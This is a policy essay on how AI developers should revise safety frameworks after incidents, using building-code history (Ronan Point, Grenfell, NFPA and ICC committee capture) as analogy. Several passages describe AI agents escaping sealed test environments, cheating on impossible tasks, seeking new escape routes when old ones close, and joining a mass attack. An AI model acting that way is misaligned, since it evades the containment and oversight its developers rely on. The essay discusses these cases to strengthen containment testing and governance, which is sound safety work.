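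Developers may resist keeping so much, because logs cost money to store and can contain trade secrets or personal data. NIST faced a related problem with buildings. Besides its recommendation on design documents, it asked for systems to preserve fire alarm data off-site or in a "black box" that could survive a fire. Its 2011 table lists no requirement for either, although a new information card gives firefighters basic facts about a building. If an AI developer has no rule about records before an incident, staff may delete or overwrite what investigators need. A reasonable minimum is to keep the full records of any reported event until the investigation ends, and a working copy of the model until its direct successors are out of use.

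### Writing a recommendation that someone can test

For most of its 30 recommendations, NIST named the standards and codes that would need to change. In its recommendation on sprayed fireproofing, it also asked for tests of whether the installed material matches what laboratories tested. The code change that followed is easy to check. Fireproofing must stick to steel nearly three times as strongly as before in buildings between 75 and 420 feet tall, and seven times as strongly in taller ones. Inspectors must also measure its thickness and bond on site. By contrast, the recommendation to "prevent progressive collapse" gave the Council an aim but no agreed threshold for meeting it, and the Council does not claim in the rule it adopted that the rule achieves that aim.

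Like the fireproofing example, a recommendation for an AI safety framework can include the finding, the clause to change, the new requirement and the result that would show the requirement had failed. "Improve communication between safety teams" includes none of these. A better version would require staff to link every report of unauthorised agent activity to other open alerts within 24 hours. The developer could test this by giving two teams separate parts of a fictional warning and checking whether one person had both parts by the deadline.

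A test can also show that a sensible recommendation is not enough on its own. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received impossible tasks by mistake. An obvious remedy is to remove such tasks. Suppose investigators run 500 impossible tasks and 500 solvable ones, and agents break the rules in 40 of the first group (8 per cent) and 10 of the second (2 per cent). If 30 per cent of the original tasks were impossible, the overall rate would be 3.8 per cent (0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 2). Removing them would lower it to 2 per cent, just under a half reduction. The investigators should then recommend both screening the tasks and a containment requirement for the cases that screening would not prevent.

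## How much a single event should change the rules

Once investigators have explained an incident, the developer has to decide how far to raise its estimate of the risk and how broad to make the new rule. The estimate depends partly on how much the developer knew beforehand, while the breadth of the rule depends on how the failure spread and what else could have started it.

### Updating the estimated risk

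Suppose a developer expects one serious escape from a test environment every ten years, or 0.10 a year, and an escape happens within the next year. The Gamma–Poisson model is a standard way to update the estimate. It assumes that events occur independently at a steady but unknown rate, and describes the uncertainty about that rate with two numbers, *a* and *b*. The developer's earlier belief is treated as if it came from seeing *a* events in *b* years, so the expected rate is *a*/*b*. The developer then adds the new events to *a* and the new time to *b*:

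new rate = (*a* + new events) / (*b* + new years)

| Evidence behind the old estimate | *a* | *b* | Old rate | After a year with one event | After a year with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years' worth | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 2/11 = 0.18 | 1/11 = 0.09 |
| One year's worth | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 1.1/2 = 0.55 | 0.1/2 = 0.05 |

The same event nearly doubles the estimate based on ten years' worth of evidence and multiplies the estimate based on one year's worth by 5.5. The second estimate is also much more uncertain, with a 95 per cent range for the true rate of about 0.02 to almost 2 events a year, compared with about 0.02 to 0.5 for the first.

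At a steady rate of 0.55 events a year, the chance of at least one event in a year is about 42 per cent (1 − e^−0.55), not 55 per cent. *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) criticises a French newspaper article for confusing an expected number of accidents with a probability. The article put the expected number of reactor accidents in Europe over 30 years at 1.22 and concluded that one was certain. By its own figures, the chance was about 70 per cent.

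The hardest number to choose is *b*. For their own estimate, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque started from an official American calculation of roughly one core meltdown per 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). They entered it as *a* = 1 and *b* = 10,000, which gives an engineering calculation as much weight as 10,000 reactor-years of experience. With that much weight, the 2011 Fukushima accident raised their estimate by only 8 per cent.

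Such calculations may not deserve so much weight. A 2008 estimate for American reactors was one meltdown per 50,000 reactor-years, but ten had occurred worldwide in about 14,500. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, concludes that the accident record is enough to reject the industry's predictions with very high confidence, even if safety standards have changed over time. But Escobar Rangel and Lévêque point out that most of the meltdowns happened in the early decades of nuclear power, and when they allow for a steady improvement in safety, their estimate comes close to the industry's.

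An AI developer that claims ten years' worth of evidence should have to explain its source. Nobody has operated today's AI agents for ten years, so most of the evidence would have to be expert judgement or test results from older models. A claim closer to one year's worth is easier to defend. The developer should also write down *a* and *b* before any incident, because afterwards people can argue for a large *b* to prevent a change or a small *b* to justify one.

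The choice of *b* will not always matter. If the developer has said it will tolerate at most 0.15 serious escapes a year, both 0.18 and 0.55 are too high, and it must act either way. If the limit is 0.30, only 0.55 is too high, so the decision depends on *b*.

### Near misses and new generations of models

Serious incidents are rare, so a developer can learn more by counting near misses too. Nuclear researchers also have to choose which events to count. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque could have counted two major accidents, ten core meltdowns, or the 67 events on a broader list. A longer list gives a more reliable estimate, but of events that are less like a disaster.

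Suppose a developer logged five near misses a year for two years and believes that one in 50 would become serious, which implies 0.10 serious incidents a year. In the third year it logs 12 near misses and no serious incident. The estimated near-miss rate rises to (10 + 12)/(2 + 1), or 7.3 a year, and the implied rate of serious incidents rises to 0.15. If the developer had counted only serious incidents, its estimate would have fallen to 0.09 or 0.05, and staff would probably have found the year reassuring, as people in the near-miss experiments did.

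The least certain figure in this calculation is the estimate that one near miss in 50 would become serious. If the true figure is one in 20, the implied rate is 0.37. Investigators can improve the estimate by replaying near misses in a sealed environment without the safeguard that stopped them.

Events with a common cause should count once. The attack on Hugging Face should count as one incident even though about 700 agents joined it, just as Escobar Rangel and Lévêque counted the three meltdowns at Fukushima as one accident. The developer also needs to allow for how much it runs its models. If it triples the number of tests, it should expect about three times as many near misses even if each test is as safe as before, so it may be better to measure *b* in test runs than in years. Better reporting can also raise the count without any increase in danger.

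The assumption of a steady rate is a more serious problem. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque tested it and found that old accidents were less informative than recent ones. In their preferred model, which gives less weight to older years, Fukushima raised the estimated rate about 44-fold according to their results table, though their abstract gives a tenfold increase. The abstract of the published version, *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2014), reports only that the increase was greater than in the simpler models. The exact multiple is therefore unreliable, but a surprise clearly changes the estimate more when older evidence is given less weight.

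A new generation of AI models weakens old evidence in the same way. The developer can multiply *a* and *b* by the share of the old evidence that still applies. This leaves the estimate unchanged but makes it respond more to new evidence. If half of the ten years' worth of evidence still applies, one event in the next year raises the rate from 0.10 to 1.5/6, or 0.25. If only a tenth applies, the rate rises to 0.55, the same as for a developer that started with one year's worth. To choose the share, the developer could run the new model through old test scenarios and see how closely its behaviour matches the previous model's.

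### Ronan Point

A developer can use the estimated rate to decide how urgently to act, but not what the new rule should cover. Britain responded to the 1968 collapse at Ronan Point with both very narrow and very broad rules.

Ronan Point was a 22-storey block of flats in east London, built from large concrete panels that supported the floors above. On 16 May 1968, about two months after its completion, a gas explosion in an 18th-floor flat brought down a whole corner of the building. London Museum's *Built to fail* reports that five people died and describes the blast as relatively minor. The blast blew out load-bearing panels, and the parts of the building that depended on them failed one after another, above and below the flat.

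The inquiry traced the gas leak to a faulty nut on a cooker's supply hose. The narrowest response, reported in Building's *What went wrong and why*, was to ban that type of nut until it had passed tests. In August, the government advised councils to turn off the gas in about 50 blocks that might collapse in the same way.

The inquiry then found that fire or wind might also start such a collapse. In November, the housing minister told Parliament that engineers might need to examine up to 200 blocks (Hansard, 1968). He did not ban gas or panel construction, because the inquiry had concluded that stronger joints and alternative means of support would remove the danger. The collapse was "inherent in its design", according to a draft minute to the Prime Minister in The National Archives' *Ronan Point collapse*. A better nut would have prevented this explosion but left the building just as vulnerable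 to anything else that destroyed a wall.

New regulations came into force on 1 April 1970, according to a written answer in Hansard (1970). They required designers of new buildings with five or more storeys to consider what would happen if any one structural member, such as a column or a length of wall, were removed. The damage had to stay within the member's storey and the ones directly above and below. Arup's *Review of international research on structural robustness and disproportionate collapse* (2011) gives the limit on each floor as 750 square feet (70 square metres) or 15 per cent of the floor area, whichever was smaller. If removing a member would cause more damage than that, the member had to withstand an extra pressure of 5 pounds per square inch.

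The 1970 rule did not mention gas. A junior minister told the House of Commons that it guarded against the effects of damage "however it is caused" (Hansard, 1970). One MP, Renée Short, wanted the government to ban gas appliances in tall blocks, which would have removed the most likely cause but not the others. In 1985, the government restated the requirement more generally, saying that an accident must not damage a building "to an extent disproportionate to the cause".

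There is some evidence that the general rule works for causes its drafters did not have in mind. In 1992, a bomb exploded six metres from Exchequer Court, a steel-framed building in London. It badly damaged columns, beams and floors, but the building stayed up. *A review of progressive collapse research and regulations* (Byfield, Kasim and colleagues) presents this as a success for the British approach. But one building is weak evidence, and the review also reports that framed buildings very rarely suffered progressive collapse in the bombing of the Second World War, long before the rule existed.

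Designing for the loss of only one structural member at a time also has limits. In 1995, a bomb in Oklahoma City destroyed three columns of the Murrah Building, and Byfield and colleagues conclude that the building would have collapsed even if it had been designed to survive the loss of one. The required pressure was also less general than the rest of the rule, because it was based on an estimate of the Ronan Point explosion. The peak pressure on the columns in Oklahoma City was about 300 times as high.

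### When to name the object that failed

Other disasters have led to rules about a particular fitting or material. In 1942, a fire at the Cocoanut Grove nightclub in Boston killed 492 people, many of whom were trying to leave through its single revolving door. Arkansas Department of Public Safety's *Cocoanut Grove Fire* credits the fire with the hinged doors now often found on either side of revolving doors. The NFPA's code also requires revolving doors to fold out of the way, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Assembly occupancy fires that wrote NFPA 101*.

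An inspector can check revolving doors in minutes, but a rule about them doesn't address locked or hidden exits. According to iDigHardware, a website about doors and their fittings, the NFPA saw few new lessons in the fire because people already knew of those dangers.

After the Grenfell Tower fire, the British government banned combustible materials in the external walls of buildings over 18 metres tall where people sleep. The rule is easy to apply because builders can check a product's fire classification, but any height limit leaves out buildings just below it. The official guidance now sets the limit at 11 metres unless builders carry out specific tests, according to The Concrete Centre's *Building Safety*.

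It makes sense for a rule to name a specific object if that object is dangerous however the accident starts. A revolving door can trap a crowd in any fire, and a combustible wall can spread a fire whatever lit it. The weak structure at Ronan Point would have been dangerous in an explosion, a fire or a storm, whereas the nut mattered only because of the gas leak.

### A narrow and a general clause for AI

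In the earlier example of an interim rule, an AI agent reached the internet from a sealed test environment on 1 September. Suppose investigators find that it got out through a fault in one piece of software, component A. The developer could add one or both of these clauses to its safety framework.

| | Narrow clause | General clause |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | No test environment may use component A | If any one safeguard fails, the others must still keep the model away from outside systems |
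| How to check it | Search the settings of every test environment | Switch off each safeguard in turn in a sealed copy, and try to get out |
| What it misses | Every other route | Several safeguards failing together |

The narrow clause can take effect the same day, as turning off the gas did. The general clause will probably require new engineering, so the developer needs evidence that the problem extends beyond component A.

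The best evidence comes from testing the design directly, which staff can do without waiting for another incident. After replacing component A, they can switch off the remaining safeguards one at a time. If the model can get out when one of them is off, the design depends on a single safeguard. If the model stays contained whichever one is off, the narrow clause may be enough.

The log of near misses can also help. Suppose it contains 12 escapes from test environments, all stopped by a later safeguard. Two routes were used three times each, and six were used once each. The Good-Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, gives the chance that the next escape will use a new route as the number of routes seen exactly once divided by the total number of escapes. Here that is 6/12, or 50 per cent, so banning known routes would leave a large part of the problem. If 11 of the 12 escapes had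 used component A, the estimate would be 1/12, or about 8 per cent, and the narrow clause would look much better.

This estimate assumes that future escapes resemble past ones, but an AI agent may look for another route when the developer closes the one it was using, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Collman and colleagues argue that against a system strongly optimised to exploit gaps, covering 99 per cent of the possible points of attack could mean defending successfully only 1 per cent of the time. The figures are illustrative, but they show why a list of banned routes is a poor main defence against a capable agent. Collman and colleagues also want developers to estimate the risk from dangers they have not identified. Developers could start by measuring the share of near misses that use new routes.

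### Whether anyone can check a general rule

Critics say general rules are vague and hard to enforce, and a clause such as "Safeguards must be robust" would be both.

The MPs who opposed the 1970 regulations had nearly the opposite complaint. Two of them, Austen Albu and Nicholas Ridley, wanted the law to state only the aim and leave the methods to professional codes of practice. They thought the detailed requirements were both rigid and ambiguous, and Ridley, a civil engineer, said civil servants had "plucked" the pressure figure "out of the air". The minister replied that it was the only figure available and that the government could change it after further research. The MPs and the minister also disagreed about the rule's likely cost.

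Both sides had a valid point, since designers could not have known whether they had met the aim without a test, but a test written into law is harder to update. The later British system puts the aim in the regulations and the tests in official guidance. An AI developer can do the same by stating in its framework that no single failure may cause containment to fail, and putting the test procedure in an annex that safety staff can tighten without revising the whole framework.

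The annex needs a pass mark. If it required the 300 clean reruns mentioned earlier with each safeguard switched off in turn, testing five safeguards would take 1,500 reruns.

Testing safeguards one at a time is not enough if they can fail together. If two safeguards each fail once in 100 runs and the failures are independent, both will fail about once in 10,000 runs. But if a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause, such as a stolen administrator password, both will fail about once in 900 runs. Staff should therefore also run tests in which safeguards that share software, passwords or operators are switched off together.

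Some AI safeguards may have no backup. British building rules call a structural member without a backup a "key element" and require it to withstand extra pressure. Arup warns that key elements create a "cliff edge", because damage increases suddenly once the load exceeds what they can bear. A developer's framework should list any safeguards without a backup. The developer should test them under conditions worse than the last incident and treat adding backups as the better long-term solution.

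A checkable rule can also make people complacent. According to The Construction Index's *burning questions for structural designers*, the Ronan Point inquiry criticised the belief that a building that complied with the regulations must be safe. Arup found that the British tests had changed little in 40 years, while typical distances between columns had roughly doubled and buildings had become lighter, with fewer internal walls to support a damaged frame. It recommended reviewing whether the loss of a single member was still the right test. AI systems change that much in far less than 40 years, so a developer should repeat its tests for every new model and check each time whether switching off one safeguard is still a demanding enough test.

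## Who writes the revision: industry influence on code committees and AI frameworks

The people who know enough to write a good safety rule often work for the firms that will have to pay to comply with it. Building codes have had this problem from the start. Places Journal's *Double Vision* traces the NFPA to an 1895 meeting in Boston between five insurance men and the president of a sprinkler company. They wanted to reduce financial losses from fire, and the codes that followed also made buildings safer. Industry influence becomes capture when firms control the process to their own advantage. The best-documented cases involve a packed meeting, reserved committee seats, pressure on state governments and misleading test reports.

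### A packed meeting at the NFPA

In 1980, the NFPA was deciding whether its National Electrical Code should allow plastic conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through a building. Almost all conduit was then made of steel. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, said it was cheaper to install and easier to bend, but some scientists were concerned that it could give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. An expert panel approved the proposal, which then needed a simple majority of the members present at the annual meeting.

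Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, and its allies recruited 230 people to join the NFPA and vote against the proposal. They spent more than $100,000 on membership, registration and attendance, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head*. Allied's 155 recruits included the wife of a sales director. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how to vote, and none of the recruits spoke. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted against it, it would have passed by 390 to 164 without them.

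The NFPA's board rejected an appeal because, it said, the steel firms had circumvented its rules but not broken them. A jury also found that Allied had broken no NFPA rule and had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. But it decided that Allied had subverted the process and unreasonably restrained trade. It awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples to $11.4 million.

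American law generally protects companies from antitrust claims when they lobby the government together. Allied argued that this protection covered its conduct because most states adopted the NFPA's code into law with little or no change. In 1988, the Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two. It held that following a private association's rules is not enough to protect a company if those rules do not stop members with an economic interest from biasing the result. The ruling applies to interested firms that have a vote, which the Court distinguished from firms that only try to persuade an independent decision-maker.

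### Reserved seats for home builders

In February 2002, the International Code Council signed an agreement with the National Association of Home Builders (NAHB), the industry's main trade group. The agreement lets NAHB nominate one-third of the voting members of the residential code committees. The Council extended the arrangement to its energy code in 2011, according to a letter to Congress from the International Code Council (2021).

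Pro Builder's *Undisclosed ICC Agreement With NAHB Allegedly Thwarts More Stringent Building Codes* (2019), summarising a New York Times investigation, reported that builders held four of the 11 votes on two committees. The agreement between the International Code Council (ICC) and the National Association of Home Builders (NAHB) was not entirely secret, because Wardell's *Code Builders* had told readers of a trade magazine that the two had signed a formal agreement. But the ICC gave Congress the text only after a House committee asked for it in 2021.

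Four votes are short of a majority on a committee of 11, but they make a proposal much harder to pass. If all four builders vote against it, its supporters need six of the other seven votes to pass it, and the builders need only two of them to defeat it.

Critics blame the agreement for slow progress on energy efficiency. After large gains in 2009 and 2012, the 2015 and 2018 editions of the energy code improved efficiency by only about 1 per cent, according to DNV's *ICC in a Pickle After Developers Argue City Voting Rights*. The timing is consistent with the critics' explanation, although the code may already have included the cheapest savings. But builders still held their reserved seats when the Council produced the 2021 edition, which the Council expected to make homes 8 to 14 per cent more efficient than the 2018 edition. The seats therefore did not give builders a veto as long as government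 officials cast the final votes.

NAHB and others appealed parts of the 2021 edition. NAHB (2020) reported that the Council's board found no breach of procedure on the first appeal, but removed two officially approved provisions because they conflicted with federal law. The Council then considered moving the energy code to a process in which committees would make the final decision. According to O’Keefe's *ICC’s Response to Congress, Including Secretive NAHB MOU*, the House committee worried that this would increase builders' influence and leave state and local officials without a meaningful say.

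The Council made the change, and the new committees follow national principles for balancing interests. NAHB (2024) encouraged its members to apply for seats. The Sierra Club (2024), an environmental group that campaigns for electric heating, says the Council gave in to the gas industry and removed measures that would have prepared new buildings for electric equipment. It says more than 90 per cent of voting members had supported the standards. Even a balanced committee has limited power if someone else can change the text after its vote.

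The Council told Congress that builders do not have disproportionate control, and that it has similar agreements with fire chiefs, state fire marshals and the swimming pool industry. The American Gas Association proposes half the members of the fuel gas committee. The Council acknowledged that it had not specifically analysed how its committees' composition affected the energy code.

### The sprinkler vote and the states that rejected it

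In 2007, 56 per cent of voters at a Code Council meeting supported requiring sprinklers in new single-family homes, but the proposal needed two-thirds, FireRescue1 reported. Supporters tried again in Minneapolis in September 2008 and won with 73 per cent of the vote, 1,282 to 470.

Walls & Ceilings, a construction trade magazine, reported that the sudden arrival of 900 fire officials had increased the vote in favour. Both NAHB and sprinkler manufacturers had helped pay for officials to attend. If all 900 voted yes, the proposal would have lost 382 to 470 without them. The sprinkler campaign may therefore have depended on mobilised voters as much as the steel firms did in 1980. However, the Council reserves the final vote for government employees with no financial stake in the outcome, whereas many of the steel firms' recruits worked for the companies that stood to gain. FireRescue1 reported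 that NAHB challenged the fire officials' right to vote and that the Council rejected its appeal.

The builders then fought the requirement in the states. Before it was due to take effect in January 2011, JLC's *State Legislators Deal Blow to Residential-Sprinkler Codes* listed 18 states whose legislators had barred state codes from requiring home sprinklers. By July 2019, 46 states had no sprinkler requirement for one- and two-family homes, although 20 of them let local governments impose one, according to NAHB's *Fire Sprinkler Mandates* (2019). Only California and Maryland had kept the full requirement. About half the states defeated it through legislation, and most of the others removed it when they adopted the code. NAHB offered its local associations sample legislative wording and answers that they could copy into their own arguments, according to its page *Fire Sprinklers*.

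ProPublica's *Fire Fight* describes how this worked in South Carolina. The state's building council voted to require sprinklers in February 2010. The builders' association spent more than $130,000 on lobbying that year, and in April the state House voted 89 to 19 to block the requirement. Legislators eventually rejected the council's whole three-year update, which left the state on its 2006 codes until 2012. They also gave themselves the power to approve future changes to the residential rules.

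The builders then gained influence over the council. The law required it to balance several interests, but aides to the new governor, Nikki Haley, checked possible appointees with the head of the builders' association, who once replied, "All three guys are good with us". Haley gave the seat reserved for a disabled person to a man to whom the association had donated a house. Her spokeswoman said that all the appointees were qualified. The council approved sprinklers again in 2012, by six to three, but soon reversed itself. The state fire marshal who had argued for them says the governor's office pushed him to resign.

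The South Carolina council lost much of its independence, even though it kept its reserved seats, because the governor's office let the industry vet candidates for those seats.

### Misleading tests before the Grenfell Tower fire

Firms can also influence a rule before anyone votes on it, by controlling the evidence. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that the makers of cladding and insulation had deliberately manipulated fire tests and misled the market. It said this "systematic dishonesty" was one very significant reason the tower had combustible cladding, according to Housing Today's *Arconic, Celotex and Kingspan slammed for ‘systematic dishonesty’ by inquiry report*.

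The Inquiry also criticised BRE, which tested products for manufacturers as well as advising the government. In 2007, a wall system containing Kingspan's K15 insulation failed a test disastrously. BRE staff privately told Kingspan that the insulation had kept burning after the flame source was out. But at the company's request, their report said only that the system as a whole had not met the criteria, according to The Construction Index's *Grenfell report exposes BRE post privatisation failings*.

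A Celotex system failed a test in February 2014. The Inquiry found that a BRE employee advised the company how to improve the system for a second test. He also knew that the second test included extra boards of fire-resistant magnesium oxide that did not appear in the test report. He denied giving the advice.

BRE and the British Board of Agrément, which certifies building products, both had commercial reasons to please manufacturers. Scottish Construction Now's *Grenfell* reported that the government had privatised BRE in 1997, which the Inquiry said exposed it to "unscrupulous product manufacturers". The Inquiry also found that the Board had an ingrained willingness to accommodate its customers.

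Even a committee with perfectly balanced seats would have received the misleading reports. A committee revising an AI safety framework could be misled in the same way if it sees only the test results the developer chooses. An outside tester should therefore send its full results, including failed tests, to every committee member and the developer at the same time.

### The industry's own case

Firms that help write codes argue that they have knowledge nobody else has. Justice Byron White, dissenting in the Allied Tube case, wrote that legislatures rely on private codes because the people who set them understand the products, and that most of these people design, make or sell those products. He feared that the ruling would deter such experts from speaking frankly. Places Journal, which is critical of industry influence, also accepts that most of the best-qualified people will come from the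 affected industries.

Home builders also emphasise cost. According to ProPublica, sprinklers add $4,000 to $5,000 to the price of an average new house. About four million single-family homes and duplexes were built in the eight years after the 2008 vote, so sprinklers in all of them would have cost $16 billion to $20 billion. Gerald Howard, the head of NAHB, said everybody wants safe homes but "everybody also wants affordable housing". A builder quoted by the Center for Public Integrity said the rule came from sprinkler manufacturers trying to benefit their own industry.

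The evidence for sprinklers was good but imperfect. A 2013 NFPA review estimated that the death rate was 82 per cent lower in homes with sprinklers, but the data were incomplete and the NFPA receives money from sprinkler manufacturers. The builders' evidence had similar problems. Two South Carolina senators who opposed sprinklers wrote to the chair of the state's building council that the cost would price 17,000 families out of the market. They did not mention that an economist who belonged to the builders' association had calculated the figure at its request. A committee can use estimates from interested parties, but it needs to know who paid for them and how they were made.

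Builders also argue that people who must carry out a rule should help make it workable. The Code Council says it wanted builders involved because they are among the main users of its codes. NAHB says its support helped persuade Texas, Utah, Indiana and Michigan to adopt the residential code. When builders in South Carolina opposed a single requirement in one edition, the state went two years without all the unrelated improvements in that edition.

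These arguments justify giving firms a full hearing and a written answer to every technical objection. They are weaker grounds for giving firms votes, because an engineer does not need a vote to explain why a rule would not work. A few votes may still be worthwhile if they make firms more willing to comply.

Practical knowledge is even harder to replace in frontier AI. Only OpenAI could have calculated the 20 per cent overhead of its new monitoring. An outside committee would have had to ask OpenAI for the figure and find a way to check it.

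### How well the safeguards worked

| Safeguard | Evidence that it helped | How firms or governments got round it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on each interest's committee seats | Builders held about a third of the votes and could not win alone | The NFPA's panel approved plastic conduit, but a packed meeting overruled it |
| Final vote reserved for public officials | Officials approved home sprinklers over builders' objections | Builders and sprinkler makers paid for officials to attend, and most states then rejected the rule |
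| Disclosure | Press reports and a congressional inquiry brought out the text of the builders' agreement | By then the agreement was almost 19 years old |
| Antitrust liability | Allied faced $11.4 million in damages | The Supreme Court ruled eight years after the vote |

Reserving the final vote for officials produced the clearest result, but officials need time and information to vote well. At one round of hearings in 2022, four Code Council committees considered about 800 proposals in nine days, or about 22 per committee per day, according to NAHB (2022). Before the online vote that autumn, NAHB (2022) published a voting guide that builders could give to their local officials. Such guides are legitimate, but an official without time to study each proposal may simply follow one.

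Antitrust liability appears to have changed the NFPA's attitude to its own procedures. In a later dispute over the electrical code, the NFPA's side argued that antitrust law requires it to police how it develops standards, according to EC&M's *NEC survives ANSI appeal*. But antitrust law mainly protects competition, so it may do little when every firm in an industry wants to weaken a safety rule, because no competitor loses business that would give it a reason to sue.

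### Who approves changes at AI developers

Code committees try to prevent the regulated industry from controlling the vote. An AI developer, by contrast, writes its own safety framework, approves changes to it and decides whether it has complied.

OpenAI's rules give the Safety Advisory Group, which advises the chief executive on changes to the Preparedness Framework, little independence. The company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, may reappoint them, and appoints the chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed. The leadership can act without the group's participation, so the group cannot block a change by delaying its advice. A board committee can demand information, and the board can reverse a decision, but the framework does not require the board to approve each revision.

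Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has more leverage than an ordinary adviser because it elects members of the board that approves changes to the policy, but it does not vote on those changes itself.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, predicts that neither the advisory group nor the board would successfully overrule OpenAI's leadership. The review does not document a case in which either tried. The short, renewable terms make the prediction more plausible, since a member who opposes the chief executive may not be reappointed.

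Responsibility for the analysis behind a revision may also have become more divided. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had assigned biological and cyber risks to different senior staff. OpenAI says the leaders for each risk all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. A change to containment rules could affect several kinds of risk, so someone at OpenAI needs to consider them together, and Jain appears best placed to do so.

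OpenAI employees can scrutinise these decisions to some extent by reporting suspected violations of the framework and asking for a summary of test results and the advisory group's recommendations. Outsiders have to rely on what the company publishes.

### When a rival has weaker safeguards

OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards because of what a competitor does. The clause applies if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires for that kind of capability if it meets three conditions:

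- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model achieve less if criminals can use an equally capable model. The critical review of the framework welcomes the promise to disclose any adjustment, but its author does not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rival.

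The third condition prevents two developers with the same clause from repeatedly undercutting each other, because neither may fall below the other. But it does not prevent both from weakening their safeguards in response to a third company. Suppose a developer's safeguards stop 99 of every 100 attempts at serious misuse. A rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 90, so the developer relaxes its own to stop 91. Another company then releases one whose safeguards stop 80, and the developer relaxes its own again, to 81. Its safeguards are still stronger than either company's, but 19 of every 100 attempts now succeed against its model, up from 1.

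The Frontier Model Forum calls this problem "risk creep". In its analysis, developers can compare a model's risk either with a fixed historical standard or with the risk that other models already create. A fixed standard is consistent but may hold back a careful developer while others go ahead. Comparing with other models can let the accepted level of risk rise gradually.

OpenAI's advisory group also considers other companies' models outside the clause. The baseline risk from those models, which changes over time, is one factor in its judgement of whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient. The three conditions do not explicitly apply to that judgement, so a rival's release could influence a decision without OpenAI publicly acknowledging it.

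An incident at another company could therefore support stricter rules, because it might reveal a danger, or looser ones, because it might show that a rival is already exposing the world to that danger. The same executives decide which argument is stronger, and their company gains commercially from looser rules. A developer could reduce this conflict of interest by measuring any relaxation against its own original safeguards as well as the rival's, and by requiring outside approval. In the example above, a limit of five successful attempts in 100 would have ruled out even the first step.

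### Cooperation between developers and the charge of capture

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing frontier AI has to a common standards body. Its report lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The report compares their frameworks and suggests that common practices might help settle the choice between fixed and moving standards. But the Forum's members are the companies the frameworks bind. The Code Council, by contrast, gives officials the final vote, and the NFPA's committees include several interest groups. The Forum itself says that deciding which risks are acceptable requires public discussion and a wide range of views.

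An agreement between competitors could stop risk creep but could also break antitrust law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

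The Allied Tube ruling suggests that publicly asking the government to impose a slowdown is close to the lobbying that the law protects. Companies would have less protection if they privately agreed to delay their own models, even if they also hoped that the government would act. Publicly supporting the same policy does not by itself prove a private agreement.

The suit could still discourage useful cooperation on revising frameworks. Telling a competitor how a safeguard failed is probably easier to defend than agreeing on a release date, but a cautious lawyer might advise against both. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A full exemption would remove one of the few legal checks on an industry that already writes its own rules. Guidance could instead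 list the kinds of incident information that developers may share.

Critics also say developers seek regulation to protect themselves from competition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers use a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

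Sacks's objection has some merit, because large companies can absorb fixed costs more easily than small ones. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company that earns $20 billion, but 20 per cent at one that earns $100 million. But a waiting period for the strongest models would mainly delay the companies at the frontier, including Amodei's. A proposal can also reduce risk even if it benefits its author, as the sprinkler manufacturers' campaign shows.

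Legislators therefore need to assess each part of such a plan separately. They can ask which companies it would bind, how much it would cost a small developer, and whether anyone other than the proposer can amend it. They could reduce the risk of capture by applying the expensive requirements only to models above a high capability threshold, and by keeping control of that threshold away from the large developers and their trade association.

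### A committee to decide on revisions

A developer could share control of its framework without a new law by setting up a standing committee of nine to vote on every substantive change, including those that follow an incident. The numbers below are a proposal based on the cases above, and no developer has tested them.

| Members | Seats | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's safety, security and engineering staff | 3 | The chief executive |
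| Technical experts with no contract with the developer | 2 | A national academy or similar scientific body |
| People who run systems that a model could damage, such as hospitals or software platforms | 2 | Their professional associations |
| People with experience of public safety investigations | 2 | A government AI institute |

The developer should have no veto over the outside members, or it could do what South Carolina's builders did. Each member would serve a single three-year term, so nobody has to please the company to be reappointed. To prevent packing, only members already serving when staff log an incident should vote on the resulting changes.

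Tightening a rule would take five of the nine votes, so the six outside members could do it even if all three company members objected. Loosening a rule or using a rival-release clause would take seven votes, so the company members would need support from four outsiders. With a simple majority, they would need only two.

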